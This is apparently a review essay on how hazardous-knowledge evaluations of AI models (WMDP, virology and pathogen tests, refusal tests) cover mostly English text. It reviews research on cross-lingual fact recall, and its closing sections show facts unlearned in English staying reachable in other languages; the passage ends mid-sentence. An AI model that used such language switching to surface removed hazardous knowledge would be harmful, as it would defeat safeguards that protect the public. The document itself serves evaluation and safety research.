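# Language and modality coverage gaps in hazardous-knowledge evaluations

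## What a hazardous-knowledge evaluation measures

A hazardous-knowledge evaluation tests whether an AI model knows facts or methods that could help someone cause mass harm, chiefly in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The models tested are mostly large language models. Their training text can include virology papers, chemistry textbooks and security manuals, so they learn material with both peaceful and violent uses. Developers run these evaluations before release to help decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. Together, the results of many tests form a capability catalogue, a record of the beneficial, neutral and dangerous knowledge a model already has.

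Much of the published evidence comes from multiple-choice tests. Each item (one question with its answer options or grading rubric) has a fixed set of answers, so a program can grade it instantly. In free-form tests, the model writes its own answer, and a human expert or an LLM judge (a second language model) grades it. In agent tasks, the model works through many steps using tools such as a command line. For example, in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) gave an Amazon model 40 security puzzles that require breaking into a practice system and retrieving a hidden string. Human uplift studies measure how much further a person gets with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. The Amazon model was also tested in an uplift study with nearly 800 participants.

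Uplift studies come closest to measuring what governments worry about, but they are slow and expensive. Automatically graded questions are cheap enough to repeat on every new model. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) found that such questions made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

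### The WMDP benchmark

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of questions that recurs throughout this literature. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built it with the data company Scale AI and a consortium of academics and technical consultants. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, put the cost at over $200,000. The published set has 3,668 English items: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. The Center for AI Safety's release announcement, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives a total of 4,157. Every item has four options, so blind guessing earns 25% on average. In the standard set-up, the evaluator takes the letter from A to D that the model rates most probable as its answer.

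WMDP bases its questions in each field on a threat model, a stage-by-stage account of what an attacker would have to do, and asks what an attacker might face at those stages. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The cybersecurity section is the largest and the least like an ordinary exam. About 300 of its questions involve reviewing program functions and 298 involve dissecting network packets, so a good share of WMDP is already something other than English prose.

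WMDP has "proxy" in its name because a public test made of truly dangerous questions would itself be a hazard. Li and colleagues therefore sorted knowledge into three levels. The lowest is general science, such as the role of mitochondria in a cell, and the highest is working instructions for a weapon. WMDP draws its questions from the middle level, which covers precursors, neighbours or components of the dangerous knowledge. These questions are meant to test indirectly for the dangerous knowledge without revealing it.

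The evidence that the proxy tracks hazardous knowledge is thin but encouraging. During review, the team removed 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish and kept them as a private test. The small open model Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after the team altered it to remove hazardous knowledge. However, this comparison covers only biology, and both sets of questions came from the same writing process and used the same format.

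The alteration was a form of unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. WMDP's second purpose is to measure how well unlearning works. Li and colleagues introduced a method that disturbs a model's internal activity on hazardous text and keeps it steady on ordinary text. The method lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology items from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above guessing, and lowered its score on a broad test of academic knowledge by only one point. But it also lowered accuracy on ordinary virology questions from 52.4% to 25.9%.

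WMDP is now largely outdated as a measure of the strongest models. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 already did well in biology but had plenty of room to improve in the other two fields. More recent figures come from the Amazon evaluation, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which compares four open models, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

| Model | Biology (%) | Cybersecurity (%) | Chemistry (%) | Source |
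|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.2 | 55.3 | 64.7 | Li and colleagues |
| Nova 2.0 Lite | about 82 | not reported | 71 | Krishna and colleagues |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 | not reported | 76.5 | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |
| Grok 4.6 | 90.0 | 90.1 | 85.3 | xAI |

Raw percentages overstate what weak models know, because guessing alone gets about a quarter of the questions right. Chance-corrected accuracy rescales them so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. With four options, the formula is (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75. On this scale, the best cybersecurity score in the table rose from 0.40 to 0.87, and Zephyr-7B scores 0.08 in biology after unlearning.

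In June 2025, Ho and Berg called WMDP largely saturated, meaning that scores had bunched near the top, and thought many of its questions resembled a science quiz more than laboratory work. Small differences between strong models now mean little. Grok 4.6 scored two points lower in chemistry than its predecessor, a difference of about eight questions out of 408. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives a margin of error of more than four points either way for its own chemistry scores.

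### Holding, expressing and disclosing a fact

Li and colleagues caution that a model with a high WMDP score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps a weapon requires. They are more confident about low scores, which they take to mean that a model likely lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. Ho and Berg take a similar view of biological benchmarks in general, treating low scores as reassuring and high scores as ambiguous.

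A model can fail to give the right answer for more than one reason. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the harmless example that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A small model whose training text never mentioned the gig does not hold the fact, so rewording the question will not help. A second model may answer correctly when asked where Oasis first played, yet fail when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. It holds the fact but cannot express it in answer to the second question. A third model, deployed on a bank's help desk with instructions to discuss only banking, could answer both questions but refuses. A refusal alone does not show whether the model holds the fact.

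A marking program gives all three models zero, but only the first is safe in the sense a reader would infer from that score. This matters much more in a test of hazardous knowledge than in a quiz on pop music.

Calderon and colleagues measured the first two causes separately. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked 13 models ten questions about each. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply the missing name either when given the original passage up to that point or when asked about it directly after the same passage. The model had to be correct in more than half of its gradable responses to at least one such question. A fact counted as known only if the model answered four questions correctly, two in each direction. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they could not reliably recall 25% to 33%. When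 allowed to reason before answering, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

In that study, rare facts were almost as likely to be stored as popular ones but much harder to recall, with a gap that often exceeded 25 points. Specialist hazardous knowledge is presumably rare in this sense, although it may also be stored less often than facts in Wikipedia, which developers tend to favour as training text. The models' handicap on reversed questions also disappeared when they only had to pick the right answer from a list. So even when the language and subject stay the same, the answer format can determine whether a test detects a fact the model has stored.

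*Inside-Out* (2025) reports a compatible result. It compared how well three models' outputs ranked candidate answers with how well a scoring method that reads the models' internal states did. The internal method found more knowledge in every case, with an average relative gap of 40%.

Disclosure is easier to separate out if the evaluator labels refusals. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection used a judge to label refusals separately from correctness on a free-form biology test. Its open-weight model Beam answered 37.9% of the questions correctly and refused 4.9%. Excluding refusals, its accuracy was 39.8%. This second figure is harder to compare across models, because models that refuse different questions are scored on different sets of questions. On three other biology tests, Reflection did not label refusals and counted them as errors.

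A model can have extensive hazardous knowledge and still refuse often. Beam ranked first of 13 models on a 100-question test of laboratory work with human pathogens, and second in how often it refused high-risk biological requests. xAI measures capability and refusals separately, and switches off its production safeguards for most capability tests. Refusals seem to be a minor issue on WMDP itself. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* found them in only one of its four models, on 0.6% of the biology items and 1.7% of the chemistry items.

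Trivial formatting problems can also interfere with marking. The instructions for three of Reflection's tests told models to replace a placeholder on the answer line with their chosen letters. The placeholder began with a dollar sign, which some models kept, and the marking program then treated their clear answers as missing. Reflection removed the symbol before marking.

### Channels and the lower bound

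A channel is the language, script, notation, modality or encoding in which someone asks a question and the model answers it. A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, image or audio. A notation is a specialist written code for technical objects, such as the letters A, C, G and T for a stretch of DNA. When the question and answer are in different languages, the pair is called a route, and Welsh to English is a different route from English to Welsh. A low-resource language is one with little text available for training models. Hausa can be low-resource despite having tens of millions of speakers.

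Let K be the set of facts a model holds, and A(c) the set it answers correctly in channel c for reasons other than luck. A(c) is a subset of K because a model cannot express facts it does not hold. The score on channel c is therefore a lower bound on what the model knows, and it does not show how much more the model knows. Luck aside, a correct answer in any channel shows that the model holds the fact, but a failure in one channel does not show that the model lacks it. Calderon and colleagues' definition of storage has the same asymmetry, since one successful context is enough to count a fact as stored.

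A catalogue of what a model can answer therefore needs the best result across all channels for each item. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 items right in English and 60 in French, including 15 it missed in English. Its English score is 70, but it answered 85 items correctly in at least one language.

A model that guesses at random on the same four-option item in ten channels will get it right at least once 94% of the time, so counting only the best result would credit almost any model with almost everything. Repeating each item reduces this problem. If each item runs eight times per channel and the model has to be right in more than half the runs, a model guessing independently passes in a given channel about 3% of the time, though it still passes in at least one of ten about 24% of the time. The threshold therefore has to rise as channels are added. Calderon and colleagues separate stored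 facts from correct answers that a model works out from other facts, which makes sense for their question, but a catalogue of dangerous capabilities can reasonably count both, since the user gets the answer either way.

The lower a model scores on the English items, the more additional knowledge could show up through other channels, such as other languages or modalities. A model that scores 90% could gain at most ten points, while the unlearned Zephyr-7B, which scores 31.2% in biology, could gain up to 69. The most reassuring scores therefore leave the most room for undetected knowledge. Li and colleagues found a possible example when they unlearned cybersecurity knowledge from another small model, Mistral-7B, and then trained it further on security text. Its WMDP performance recovered, but their experiment does not show whether the old knowledge resurfaced or the model learned it again.

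## Which languages and input formats current evaluations test

Developers test for hazardous knowledge mainly with written questions, though several also use images. Few state which language their questions are in. When their reports include multilingual scores, these usually measure general ability. A report may therefore show how well a model answers exam questions in Hindi but not whether anyone tested its knowledge of virology in Hindi.

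### Reflection's tests of Beam

The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which Reflection published in November 2026, is a good case study because it gives the size of each test and, for the biology knowledge tests, a human score for comparison. It covers four such tests, all in text.

| Test | Subject | Questions used | Beam (%) | Expert reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting | 200 | 48.5 | 33 |
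| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | 96 | 37.9 | 14 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with pathogens of biosecurity concern | 100 | 61.0 | 31 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, second version | Virology methods and troubleshooting | 107 of 279 | 52.0 | 21.1 |

On every test except virology, the expert figure is a score that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reports as higher than the typical expert's. On the molecular biology and pathogen tests, each expert answered only questions in their own field, while the models answered every question.

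World-Class Biology requires written answers. The other three tests list four to ten statements per question, and the model must select every correct statement and no wrong ones. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right about one time in 15 and a ten-statement question about one time in 1,000. Guessing therefore contributes far less to a score of 52% on these questions than it would to the same score on WMDP.

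The virology test has the largest gap in format. Of its 279 questions, 172 need images, so Reflection used only the 107 text-only questions and cautions against reading its results as performance on the full test. The comparison with experts still holds, because their 21.1% score comes from the same subset. But Beam's 52% on the subset is consistent with a full-test score anywhere from about 20%, if it got every image question wrong, to about 82%, if it got them all right.

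Reflection does not name a language for any of its hazard tests. The language of the chemistry test is still known because its questions come from WMDP. Beam answered 62.4% of these questions correctly, or 0.50 after correcting for chance. Scores for the models in Reflection's comparison ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%.

The refusal tests have the same gap. One consists of 542 text-only biology prompts, of which 398 are high-risk requests that a model should refuse and 144 are harmless. Reflection doesn't state their language either. Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests and responded as expected to 97.2% of the harmless ones. To check for unnecessary refusals, Reflection also used a sample of 100,000 everyday prompts filtered to English. Beam refused 2.3% of these, but that rate may not hold for users writing in other languages.

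Beam's tests go beyond ordinary prose in other ways. In two agent tasks, the model uses a command line and other software tools to work on DNA sequences. In 50 hacking challenges, it examines source code or compiled programs, or probes a live target.

The word "multilingual" can also mislead, because it sometimes refers to programming languages rather than human ones. Beam scored 78.3% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which measures how well a model fixes software problems in nine programming languages.

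### Reports from other developers

Amazon added an image test between its two reports on Nova models, both of which accept text, images and video. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) used WMDP and two tests of laboratory protocols, and mentions neither images nor the language of the questions. An outside firm also chose 120 biology prompts and had three experts score each response. Nova Premier answered 78 directly, and the experts gave those answers an average of 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy. Amazon does not say what language these prompts were in.

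For Nova 2.0 Lite, Amazon added a set of 105 chemicals, each classed as dangerous, safe or contested. The model sees images of their structures, some noisy, and has to recognise each chemical, assess its hazards, and either answer accurately or decline. Krishna and colleagues say the test measures the trade-off between safety and usefulness. Its score therefore mixes knowledge with willingness to answer. Neither Nova report describes a chemical or biological test that uses video.

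Nova 2.0 Lite also scored 29% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with an average of 22.1% that Amazon gives for expert virologists with internet access. Amazon does not state whether the model saw the images. This 29% should not be compared with Beam's 52%, because the two companies may have used different versions of the test and different mixes of text and images.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists five automated biology tests, including virology questions with images. An earlier comparison by the Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025), listed image-based virology among Anthropic's tests for Claude 4 Opus. It found no biological or chemical tests for DeepSeek R1.

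In its card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic does not name a language in the summary of the biology tests. It notes elsewhere that Claude typically replies in the user's language and that the quality of its output varies by language. The chapter on general capabilities includes results on three multilingual tests, GMMLU, MILU and INCLUDE. Anthropic also lists multilingual evaluations among the general capability tests for Claude Opus 5. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* likewise groups multilingual performance with reasoning and tool use. Google publishes assessments of severe risks separately, as in the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers weapons, cybersecurity and other domains.

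General multilingual scores are useful background but cannot replace hazard tests. School and university subjects have textbooks in many languages, while specialist laboratory knowledge may be written down in only a few, so a model's performance gap between languages could be larger for virology than for general exams. The gap could also be smaller if the model transfers knowledge between languages well.

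Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, has the most explicit list of test languages. For the first release, the developers manually checked several subjects, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards. *Apertus* (2025) mentions low-resource languages under a different heading, the models' suitability for information operations (organised attempts to manipulate public opinion).

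The developers widened this for the next version and, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), run every case in their manual safety evaluation in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They chose Serbian, written in Cyrillic, as a low-resource language with a different alphabet and a notable number of users in Switzerland. It is a mild example of a low-resource language, since far more text exists online in Serbian than in Hausa. The tester plays a malicious user who pretends to have harmless interests over several conversations, which is closer to real misuse than a quiz.

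The table compares the tests for which a developer gives enough detail.

| Model | Test | Language named by the developer | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | Four biology knowledge tests, 503 questions | None | Text |
| Beam | WMDP chemistry, 408 questions | None (the items are in English) | Text |
| Beam | Biology refusal test, 542 prompts | None | Text |
| Nova Premier | Expert-scored biology, 120 prompts | None | No images mentioned |
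| Nova 2.0 Lite | Virology Capabilities Test | None | Use of images not stated |
| Nova 2.0 Lite | Chemical structures, 105 chemicals | None | Images and text |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Virology Capabilities Test | None in the summary of tests | Images and text |
| Apertus 1.5 | Manual safety evaluation | English, German, French, Italian, Serbian | Conversations |

Language may matter less in cybersecurity, where much of the material is software. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on evaluations such as OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147, and Reflection's hacking challenges end when the model retrieves a hidden string. Translating the instructions would change only a small part of what the model reads. This is a guess, but developers could easily check it, because a program can grade the result whatever language the instructions are in.

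Anthropic and Amazon try to find the best score a model can reach. Anthropic ran its automated chemical and biological tests on several training snapshots of Sonnet 5 and on a version without safeguards, then reported the highest score. Amazon reports the best of three reasoning settings for Nova 2.0 Lite. Both companies vary the model but not the questions. The same reasoning supports also varying the language of the questions, provided the evaluator accounts for the extra chances to guess correctly.

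How much the untested languages and formats matter depends on what a developer concludes from its tests. Reflection rated Beam's biological and chemical risks as Limited, which it defines by comparison with similar open-weight models. Knowledge that the tests missed would change that rating only if Beam had more of it than those models, so a new test in Arabic, for example, would have to include them as well.

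A high rating is more secure than a low one, because poor results in another language would not overturn it. OpenAI, for example, rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. Anthropic already applies to Sonnet 5 the protections it uses for models that might help people with basic technical training make known weapons, so further evidence of that ability would change little. But Anthropic also concludes that Sonnet 5 cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons, and this conclusion depends on the tests having missed nothing important.

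### Surveys of multilingual safety research

Academic work on multilingual safety is growing, but most of it concerns harms other than the misuse of hazardous knowledge. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 300 papers published from 2020 to 2024 with "safe" or "safety" in their abstracts. All came from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional society for language-processing research. The team discarded 28% as unrelated to language model safety.

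Of the remaining papers, 169 studied only English and 49 studied at least one other language. The difference grew from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024 (118 versus 35), mostly because the field expanded. English-only work made up roughly three quarters of the papers in both 2023 and 2024. Chinese was the second most studied language, with about a tenth as many papers as English.

Yong and colleagues also found that 50.6% of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, while every other paper did. When a hazard evaluation doesn't name its language, most readers would assume English, but they can't tell whether it tested only English or also included other languages without recording them.

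Developers' safety work also lagged behind their models' language support. Of 24 highly ranked models with published reports, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but the reports for only five described multilingual safety training and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

The review sorted safety papers into jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), toxicity and bias, factual errors, privacy, policy, and general alignment. It had no category for weapons-relevant knowledge. This may be partly because its search would have missed biosecurity papers that appeared at machine-learning conferences or whose abstracts contained neither search word.

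Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026. Of these, 27 measure safety and 10 measure general language ability. Thirty-four use only text. Of the three that go beyond text, two are safety benchmarks. One tests toxic speech in 30 languages, and the other combines images and text in 10 languages. The third is a general benchmark for Indian languages that includes text, images and speech.

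Seven of the 27 safety benchmarks focus mainly on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten general ones. The second figure probably overstates how common such work is, because Mustafa and Wu chose the general benchmarks to illustrate methods. Still, these benchmarks show that researchers can build tests in low-resource languages. One of them, AfroBench, covers 64 African languages.

The survey also shows why a count of languages can mislead. DuoGuard's developers claim that the safety filter supports 29 languages, but they evaluated it in only four. Another filter, WildGuard, scored 78.89% in Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, and 2.32% in Tamil, which is also used there. An average of the two scores would not reflect the filter's performance in either language.

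Even a test in the right language may not match how people write. Eighteen of the 27 safety benchmarks do not account for dialects or for mixing languages within a conversation. This count is approximate because two reviewers who scored a sample of the benchmarks often disagreed about this. Mustafa and Wu then tightened their definitions and revised the scores.

The safety benchmarks in the survey measure jailbreak resistance, content moderation performance, and harms such as hate speech and toxicity. They score outputs for acceptability, rather than for correctness as hazardous-knowledge evaluations do. Some jailbreak tests may include requests about weapons, but a test that scores only compliance would give a confident wrong answer the same score as an accurate one. A developer could therefore test a model thoroughly for hate speech in Swahili without learning whether it can troubleshoot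 a failed cell culture in that language.

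## How a fact learned in one language is recalled in another

A model that learned a fact in English may fail to give it when asked in Japanese. Answering takes three steps. If asked in Japanese for the main religion of Thailand, the model has to understand the question, retrieve the fact that it is Buddhism, and write the Japanese word for Buddhism. A failure at any step gives a wrong answer, and an accuracy score does not show which step failed.

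Multilingual models can learn a fact in one language and recall it in another because they represent meaning partly the same way across languages. A model processes text through a series of layers. In the middle layers, a Japanese question and its English translation produce similar patterns of activity, while activity in the early and late layers depends more on the language.

### Where recall fails

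Researchers can test comprehension separately from recall by giving a model a text that contains the answer. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) gave five models the same articles in English, Portuguese and 16 other languages. The questions stayed the same and the models always answered in English. Scores, based on word overlap with a reference answer, were about 17% lower for the 16 languages than for English. Languages with less available text tended to show larger losses, although the loss was smaller for Swahili than for Portuguese. Losses were largest on questions about details stated in the text or spread across it, not on questions that needed interpretation. The loss may be smaller on short exam questions, which give a model less to misread than an article does, but it could be as large on troubleshooting questions that describe a failed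 experiment at length.

*XHotpotQA* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2026) reports a similar pattern for questions that combine facts from two passages. Scores were 10 to 16 points lower when neither passage was in the question's language than when one was, though the two groups contained different questions.

*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal activity of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, as it completed sentences about 477 facts in English and five other languages. The study used the logit lens, which converts the activity at each layer into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. When the model answered a Japanese prompt correctly, the English answer was usually the top prediction in the later middle layers, and the Japanese word replaced it only at the end.

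The model answered correctly 21.3% of the time in languages other than English. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer appeared inside the model. In the other 78.3%, the English answer never ranked first. These errors include both facts the model failed to retrieve and facts it never learned, and unlearned facts are probably common in such a small model.

Lu and colleagues then adjusted the model's internal activity to make it behave more as it does when translating. When the model had found the English answer, its final answer was correct 68% of the time, up from 40%. A second adjustment, aimed at retrieval, brought out more correct English answers, so the model had stored some facts that seemed missing. Putting five worked examples in the prompt worked better than these adjustments, and an evaluator can do that without access to the model's internals.

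A model that recalls a fact in two languages may have learned it separately in each, rather than transferring it from one to the other. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested this by training an English model further on Persian text. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every mention of the facts' subjects from the Persian text and chose wrong answer options that the model couldn't eliminate by loose association. They found very limited evidence that facts had transferred from English to Persian. *Skill Issue* (2026) cites earlier studies with similar findings, including evidence that models often store a fact twice instead of sharing one copy between languages.

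Output failures can produce strange answers, and *PolyFact* (2026) lists random numbers, the word "what" and mixtures of several languages among a base model's wrong answers. Models also give names in the wrong language. A strict marking program would reject "Buddhism" if the expected answer were the Japanese word, even though the user would have the answer.

| Step | Typical sign of failure | A way to check |
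|---|---|---|
| Understanding | A fluent answer to a different question | Have the model restate the question in English |
| Retrieval | A plausible but wrong answer | Add worked examples, or ask in another language |
| Output | Garbled text, or the right name in the wrong language | Let the model answer in another language |

None of these checks is conclusive. A faulty translation of the question, for instance, can look just like a failure to understand it.

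### Asking in one language and answering in another

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, tested the output step by changing only the language of the answer. They used 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors, whom the models could not have learned about beforehand. They translated the English questions and answers into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and taught the facts to copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in one language at a time. A second model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, and human reviewers agreed with it 89% of the time.

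At first, the model recalled few of the facts when questioned in a language other than the one it had learned them in. On the questions used for the main comparison, the copy taught in English scored 93 in English but only 10 to 15 in the other languages. The team then kept each question in its original language and added one sentence telling the model to answer only in the language it had learned the facts in. The table shows how many points this added.

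| Facts taught in | English question | Chinese question | German question | Russian question | Turkish question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | +29 | +61 | +30 | +27 |
| Chinese | +11 | – | +10 | +12 | +12 |
| German | +33 | +22 | – | +5 | +18 |
| Russian | +20 | +8 | +15 | – | +7 |
| Turkish | +33 | +11 | +22 | +17 | – |

All 20 routes improved, by about 20 points on average. The added sentence contains no information about the authors, so if the model can name an author's genre in English after a German question, it must have understood the question and recalled the fact. In that case, when it earlier failed to answer in German, it knew the fact but could not express it in German. A test that accepted only German answers would have counted the fact as missing.

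The model's internal activity fits this explanation. Through most layers, questions in other languages produced patterns similar to those for the English versions. The similarity fell sharply in the last layers when the model answered in the question's language, but much less when it answered in English. Xiang and colleagues treat this as suggestive, because similar patterns do not prove that the model uses the same fact.

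The added sentence was in the answer language, so a German question ended with a line of English. That line may have helped the model recall facts it had learned in English, as well as changing how it expressed them. Writing the instruction in German would help separate these effects. In either case, the model had learned the fact and a German-only test missed it.

Changing the answer language closed only about a quarter of the total gap between asking in the taught language and asking in another, assuming the starting scores match those in the main comparison. Lu and colleagues traced a similar share of errors, 21.7%, to the output step. The methods differ too much for the match to mean much, but both results suggest that output is a minor part of the problem.

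Xiang and colleagues also compared these gains with how far unlearning spreads. They trained the models to respond to questions about a few authors in one language by saying they did not know the answers, then measured how much the scores fell in the other languages. In the copy taught in Turkish, for example, scores had risen by 33 points on English questions and 11 on Chinese questions. Unlearning in English lowered the Turkish score by 55 points, while unlearning in Chinese lowered it by 17.

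Across language pairs, the gains correlated moderately with the spread of unlearning. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, was 0.50, so one quantity accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well their rank orders agree, was 0.60. The link has clear exceptions. The largest gain, 61 points, came from German questions answered in English, yet unlearning in German lowered the English score by only 17 points.

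The correlation supports the idea that a model can reach the same stored fact from two languages even when it answers well in only one of them. But the language pairs all come from the same five languages, so they are not independent evidence. The team also taught the facts briefly after the model's main training, and facts learned from scattered text during main training may behave differently.

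### The gap in general knowledge

The strongest models show much smaller gaps on general exams. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares several models on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge in 42 languages. The average for low-resource languages covers 12 of them, including Hausa, Yoruba and Nepali.

| Model | English (%) | Low-resource average (%) | Lowest language (%) |
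|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.9 | 83.8 | 76.7 (Igbo) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.9 | 85.5 | 80.8 (Igbo) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.4 | 89.4 | 86.2 (Yoruba) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 93.1 | 87.2 | 82.4 (Yoruba) |

The accuracy gap with English depends heavily on the language. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 91.0% in 15 high-resource languages such as French and Chinese, two points below its English score, but scored 16 points below English in Igbo. Correcting for guessing widens the Igbo gap to 22 points, with scores of 0.91 in English and 0.69 in Igbo. Because the model only has to pick an option, most of this loss probably comes from understanding the question and retrieving the fact, and a free-form test could show a larger loss.

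Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page covers newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and gives each score as a percentage of the same model's English score. On that scale, Sonnet 4.6 would get 83% in Igbo, but random guessing would get 27%.

Reasoning also affects multilingual scores. Sonnet 4.6 scored about seven points higher on Global MMLU with reasoning at maximum effort than with it switched off. A developer that tests English with reasoning and other languages without it would therefore exaggerate the gap between them.

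Models sometimes score higher in another language than in English. On MILU, a test of culturally grounded knowledge in English and ten Indian languages, Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.8% in Hindi and 91.7% in English. The other four models in Anthropic's comparison also scored slightly higher in Hindi than in English, although scores in most of the other Indian languages were lower than in English.

Sonnet 4.6 missed only 7.1% of the English questions on Global MMLU, so all the other languages together could add at most 7.1 points to its English score.

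### Facts found mainly outside English

Most translated exams start from English questions, so they cannot measure what a model learned mainly from sources in other languages. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) built *MultiLoKo* to test this knowledge. For each of 31 languages, they took popular Wikipedia pages and kept passages of mainly local interest, such as one about a Swedish singer little known abroad. Native speakers wrote 500 questions per language, and human translators put the non-English ones into English. The published results use half of the questions and require the answer to match a reference word for word.

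Models usually did better when asked in the source language than when asked the same question in English. The average advantage was 6.1 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 6.4 for the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 3.1 for GPT-4o. These differences are sizeable because even the best model averaged only 34.4% in the source languages. The advantage also varied by language, from −10 to +16 points for Gemini. Several weaker models did better in English. Hindi was an exception among the languages, as models did reasonably well in it but better when asked in English.

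Gemini 2.0 Flash often answered a question correctly in only one of the two languages, which the averages don't show. Of the questions it answered correctly in at least one language, it answered only 46% correctly in both. A rough calculation from the averages gives about 28% correct in English, 34% in the source language and 43% in at least one, so an English-only test would have missed about a third of the facts the model could give.

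Some of that third may come from strict marking, because a local name can have several spellings in English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared to do 24 points better in the source languages only because the marking program could not read the format of its English answers, and Hupkes and Bogoychev excluded it from their analysis of transfer. The models they tested are now old, and the gap may have shrunk since.

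More recent work also finds that English is weak for recalling local facts. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) chose subjects with a Wikipedia article in only one of the test languages and asked about them in the others. They compared several prompting methods on six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. Accuracy was 9 points higher than with a direct answer when the model reasoned in English, and 15 points higher when it first considered where the fact came from and then chose a language. Reasoning in the question's own language added only 6 points, so most of the 15-point gain came from changing language.

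For facts that Wikipedia covers in every test language, English speakers lose much less. Diskind and colleagues gave the model 13 attempts at each English question and counted how often at least one was right. The figure was 84.0% when all 13 attempts were in English and 87.2% when each was in a different language. For Chinese questions, the same change raised the figure from 63.6% to 80.1%. Luck inflates all four figures, but the comparison suggests that repeating an English test can reveal nearly as much widely documented knowledge as adding 12 languages.

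The value of testing for hazardous knowledge in several languages depends largely on which languages the facts are written in. If the relevant science is mostly in English, testing in other languages may add little to a thorough English test. If some of it appears mainly in Russian textbooks or Chinese journals, for example, an English test and its translations could miss it. Evaluators would need specialists who read those sources to write new questions from them.

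## Facts removed in English that remain reachable in other languages

Unlearning experiments are the clearest test of whether a model can still hold a fact that seems to be gone in English. Researchers usually invent facts, teach them to the model, remove them in one language and then ask about them in others. Because they invented the facts, they know exactly which ones the model learned, whereas nobody has a complete list of what an ordinary model has learned.

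Sondej and Yang (2025) give a harmless example in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. They calculated a change to a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, that would make it less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", then estimated how strongly the same change would affect other sentences. The effect was 54% as strong on the German version, 48% on the Spanish, 16% on the Russian and 4% on the Portuguese. It was 84% as strong on the English sentence "The capital of Spain is Madrid", so the change would affect a different fact in English more than the same fact in any of the other four languages. Sondej and Yang suggest that the effect carries over when the words look alike, as with "is", "ist" and "es", but that does not explain why Portuguese differs so much from Spanish.

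### Measuring what is left

*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this problem. It covers 174 language-script pairs, 101 of them low-resource. A language written in two scripts counts twice. Most of the facts tested are details about invented authors, such as the genre an author writes in.

The researchers used three small open models: Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They made 27 copies of each model and taught each copy the facts in a different language. They taught 22 more copies in total the facts in three to six languages at once. This gave 103 fine-tuned checkpoints, or saved copies of a model after extra training. They then applied each of three unlearning methods separately to every single-language copy, which produced 243 unlearned checkpoints. Another 44 came from Tiny Aya copies taught in three languages, for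 a total of 287.

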